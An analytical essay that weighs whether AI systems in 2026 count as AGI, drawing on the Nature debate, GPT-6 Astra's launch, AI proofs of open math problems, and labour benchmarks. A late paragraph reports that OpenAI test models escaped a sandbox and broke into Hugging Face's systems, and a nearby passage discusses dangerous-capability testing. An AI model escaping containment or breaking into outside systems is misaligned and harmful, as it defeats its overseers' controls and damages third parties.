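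One of these claims can be true while the others are false. If developers trained a system separately for every existing office job, it might do most paid work and still be unable to learn a new job. A system that learned as well as a bright ten-year-old would have the causes of general intelligence, but it would know less law than GPT-5, and few companies would want to use it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A system could therefore stop being AGI under the charter's definition without changing. For example, if governments began to pay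 people for looking after their elderly parents, the share of paid work that a language model can do would fall. ARC Prize's definition, based on learning new skills efficiently, concerns the causes of general intelligence rather than its results.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they look for breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each area.

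Chen and colleagues drop any requirement for general intelligence that individual people don't meet. Nobody knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so they don't require a machine to. They also don't require it to work like a brain or outperform the best humans.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, for which they can cite a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than that, and from their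 behavior alone.

All three tiers consist of results, and the authors' answers to objections also rely on results. One objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of text. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the essay on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, includes their reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two do play chess equally well, but if both took up Go, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year. The reply therefore works only if general intelligence consists of skills someone already has, rather than the ability to acquire new ones.

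Chen and colleagues treat autonomy similarly. They compare a language model to the oracle at Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question accurately, even if it never started anything on its own. Will Conner, commenting on the blog, thought this too quick, because general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them. Another reason to doubt the comparison is that a real system makes mistakes, and one that never acts on its own can't find them by trying things out. Autonomy may therefore be a cause of learning, even if a perfect oracle wouldn't need it.

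The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A shopper can tell at a glance that the apples in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper knew that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation apples. Maudlin thinks we should be similarly careful with machines that engineers built to produce human-like answers. This is a good reason to look harder, but when asked whether any performance, however good, would be enough to show intelligence, Maudlin said no. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being impossibly large. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

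Three other critics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, replied in *Nature* itself. A longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of the term. AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and the critics see no evidence that any system has met that standard. They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. For instance, pigeons have learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them, but it doesn't follow that the pigeons could reason about people.

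The best evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer is an experiment on judging how reliable news sources are. Language models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour gives no insight into whether a system has the components of general intelligence. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers found this difference by observing how the verdicts responded to uncertainty, without needing to know how the models worked. People and models can give the same final answers and still differ in important ways, but a more detailed test can reveal those differences.

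Much of this exchange is about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues argue that models have the results of general intelligence, and their critics argue that models lack some of its causes, such as transfer and flexibility. Both could be right. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This can mislead a reader who agrees that a model has general intelligence into assuming that it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, or that it can learn a new job as a person would.

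The two sides do disagree about one matter of fact. Some critics say that language models only recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reject this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models had by then solved some open problems in mathematics, including a few posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But they say the models did so by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open because hardly anyone had worked on them.

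### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the briefing, according to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently described it in similar terms.

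A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his claim false, but popularity is evidence that people find a product useful, not that it has general intelligence.

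AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra against tests that others had proposed, which also differ in what they measure. Turing's imitation game tests for a result, human-like conversation. The Nilsson Employment Test measures whether a machine can do paid human jobs. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test comes closest to testing a cause, because it measures how well a system adapts to environments that a program generates during the test. For two of the oldest tests, including Turing's, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

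Apart from its ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra's published scores ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent evaluators warned that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. If so, the scores partly reflect the work of the people who wrote the prompts, and a user with an ordinary question may get a worse answer than the scores suggest.

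Researchers who commented on Astra mostly disagreed about what AGI would require. Information Age interviewed Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales. Musser spoke to Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who both worked on AGI long before companies began using the term, and to Blaise Agüera y Arcas.

| Researcher | What AGI would take | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
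| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks, even if the system does them badly | Yes, with early language models |
| Walsh | Matching all human cognitive capabilities | Probably not |
| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less | No |
| Goertzel | A creative spark, as well as speed | No |

Agüera y Arcas and Walsh both judge AGI by results, but they set very different standards. Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared those models to ENIAC, a slow, unreliable 1945 computer that could run any kind of program. Walsh expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The two views are compatible, because a system could be general in the way ENIAC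 was and still fail at some easy tasks.

Bach's standard is based on a cause of general intelligence, the ability to learn from little data. It would exclude any model that needed training on most of the internet, however well it performed afterwards. It is also stricter than human-level intelligence requires, since a system would have to learn better than people do. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster but did nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone.

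Marcus pointed to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen in 2024 for a bet about AI. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. He also predicted that Astra would do best in "verifiable domains", where a program or an expert can easily check the answer.

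The Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"; 虎嗅网, 2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how close the company was to AGI. About a week before the launch, Altman said the company wasn't quite there, and at about the same time its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put it 80% of the way. The commentary concludes that this disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would argue about it if it had. But people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a word applies, just as biologists know in detail what viruses do and still argue about whether they are alive.

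### Proofs of famous open problems

A few days after the launch, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution stops making sense. This result settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems and is much harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. In an interview reported in 张's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识*, Brockman presented it as a sign that AI can now generate new knowledge.

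In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same day, it released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. In December, *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that an Anthropic model had settled a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces in a five-page paper.

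The simplest explanation for a correct answer is that the model had seen it before, and this has happened in mathematics. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems replied that the model had only found solutions in existing papers, and the vice president deleted the post. Anything similar is very unlikely to have happened in autumn 2026, because specialists had worked on the problems from that autumn for decades and would almost certainly have known about a published solution.

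Mathematics has no short list of moves to search, unlike chess, where search replaced thought. A mathematician can introduce a new definition at any step, prove a smaller result first or borrow an idea from another field. A program that tried every possibility would make no progress, so the models must have had some way of telling which ideas were promising.

Mathematics does resemble chess in having fixed rules. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players between 2015 and 2017, learned through this kind of training to pick out promising moves in a game with far too many possibilities to search, but it could only play Go. A model might likewise become excellent at judging what to try in mathematics without getting much better at anything else.

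The autumn proofs come from quite different branches of mathematics, including fluid flow, wave analysis and quantum theory, so a trick for one type of problem can't explain them all, though a method that works across mathematics could. Language models can also write software and discuss law, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. The proofs don't show whether the ability behind them also improves the models' work outside mathematics.

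The proofs seriously weaken the argument that Quattrociocchi and colleagues made earlier in the year. Nobody can say that these problems had stayed open because mathematicians overlooked them. The claim that models only recombine known techniques is harder to assess, and it may well be true of some of the proofs. When five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work it relied on.

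But human mathematicians also build most proofs from known techniques, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. If recombining techniques is enough to settle Navier–Stokes, then recombination is much more powerful than the critics suggested. To keep their argument, the critics would have to say in advance what would count as a proof that isn't a recombination. Otherwise they can call any proof a recombination once they have seen how it works.

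They also doubted that the earlier solutions showed problem-solving that works in every domain, and that doubt still holds because a series of proofs is evidence from only one domain. The tiers in Chen and colleagues' essay have the same limitation. Settling Navier–Stokes surely counts as the kind of discovery that the superhuman tier requires, so by the essay's standard it strengthened the case for general intelligence. But that tier is harder than the others without being broader, so a system could reach it in a single subject.

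Anyone who argues that Astra is AGI because AI proved these results is combining the abilities of several systems. AGI Society reports that an internal model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Anthropic's counterexample also came from an internal model.

The proofs are still far better evidence of general intelligence than chess was, because neither copying nor exhaustive search can account for them. The explanation that best fits what is known so far is that the models have some of the causes of general intelligence, including the ability to reason at length and to recognise promising ideas, but are weak in another, the ability to judge their own work, and a proof checker makes up for this. If so, the same companies' models should do noticeably worse on work that no program can check.

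### Research and freelance work

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models worked at the level of a contractor.

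The models' mistakes on research tasks are more informative than their grades. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This looks like a weakness in metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A model that writes a flawed proof can try again after the checker rejects it, but no checker rejects a mediocre research report, so the model will stop if it rates the report as good.

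The study is limited as evidence about AGI because Epoch AI hires skilled researchers, and most people would also fail to meet its standard. The models it tested were not the internal ones that found the proofs. But the study shows that two models with the same benchmark results can differ by 17 percentage points on real tasks, which is a problem for inferring general ability from benchmarks.

The Remote Labor Index gives a better idea of how much paid work AI can do. It tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

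Astra therefore wasn't AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter. It matched professionals on about a fifth of these projects, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely. Fable 5.2 also fell short of the charter's "most". However, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, and it could pass half within another year even if progress is much slower.

These figures also weaken one of the arguments made by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They cited 2023 research to support the claim that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, along with an estimate that AI would raise overall productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years. The research on tasks is now out of date, at least for remote projects. The productivity estimate may turn out to be right, but companies can be slow to adopt a capable system because of cost, regulation or habit,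 so low productivity growth is weak evidence of what the system can do.

Scores on the index may have risen because models became better at learning what an unfamiliar client wants, or because they were trained on a great many similar projects, and the rise alone doesn't show which. A client's project is usually new in its details, so memorised answers are unlikely. But the same kinds of project recur, and developers have good commercial reasons to train models on them.

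According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6 could work alone for about 12 hours if it had to succeed half the time, but for only about 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. An employer might give it the longer tasks and discard the failures if the finished work is easy to check, but would otherwise have to stick to shorter tasks or pay someone to do the checking.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts about work with little training data depend heavily on whether a system has the causes of general intelligence or only many of its results. In the interview about Navier–Stokes, Brockman said that with help at this level, curing diseases and developing new drugs were coming within reach. That follows if the proof came from an ability that also works in biology, but not if it came from intensive practice with a proof checker, because no program can check within seconds whether a drug works. Laboratory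 experiments can take months, and clinical trials take years.

Running a small business is another task with slow feedback and few written records of what went wrong. 虎嗅网 describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without accounting for the consequences. One shop is weak evidence, and many human owners also lose money in their first few months. But avoiding these mistakes required no specialist knowledge, and a system that lacked only information about shops should have been able to learn from the first unpaid bill.

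Brockman has also given some evidence on the other side. In an interview summarised by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, he said that OpenAI had spent much of the year writing instructions to show its models the right way to do various jobs inside the company. He said those instructions made Astra's results worse, because the model found better methods than the ones people had written. If this holds for many kinds of job, it suggests an ability that goes beyond practised routines, but so far it's an anecdote from the company that sells the model.

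The same question affects how people assess risk. Safety testers often check whether a model has a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. If models get each skill from specific training, it is fairly reassuring when a model fails the test, and developers can leave out material that would teach the skill, much as Rathi and Radford removed medical text. Failure is much less reassuring if the model is good at learning and reasoning in general, because it might later learn the skill from a manual or work out a method that the testers hadn't considered.

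In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Brockman reportedly admitted that the sandbox was flawed and that the AI had found a creative way out. The escape doesn't prove that the models had general intelligence, since developers train models on computer security. But a tester who checked only a list of known escape methods might have missed this one.

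OpenAI delayed Astra to do more safety testing after it found that the model's hacking ability could reach the company's "critical" level. That level is defined by a result, which is that the model finds and exploits unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Testers could get earlier warning by also measuring how fast a model improves at a dangerous task with a little instruction or practice. This would distinguish a model that is close to learning the task from one that isn't, even if both fail today.

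For several years, a great deal of money also depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI insisted on a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to keep something so important from belonging to one company, but according to 虎嗅网, the contract never clearly defined AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second condition, which would end Microsoft's exclusive rights when OpenAI's systems could generate around $100 billion in profits.

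Profit is much easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for it. A company could earn $100 billion from a collection of narrow products, while a generally intelligent system might earn much less if competitors sold similar systems cheaply.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also agreed that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including those made after AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts were supposed to decide. Even if they had accepted the definition in OpenAI's charter and counted the jobs a system can do, they would still have had to decide which jobs count, how reliably the system must do them and how much human help it may have.

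Under the earlier terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the expert panel. The panel will probably never have to answer it, because in April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and the revenue-sharing arrangement until 2030, whatever OpenAI declares. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, his statement did not affect Microsoft's rights.
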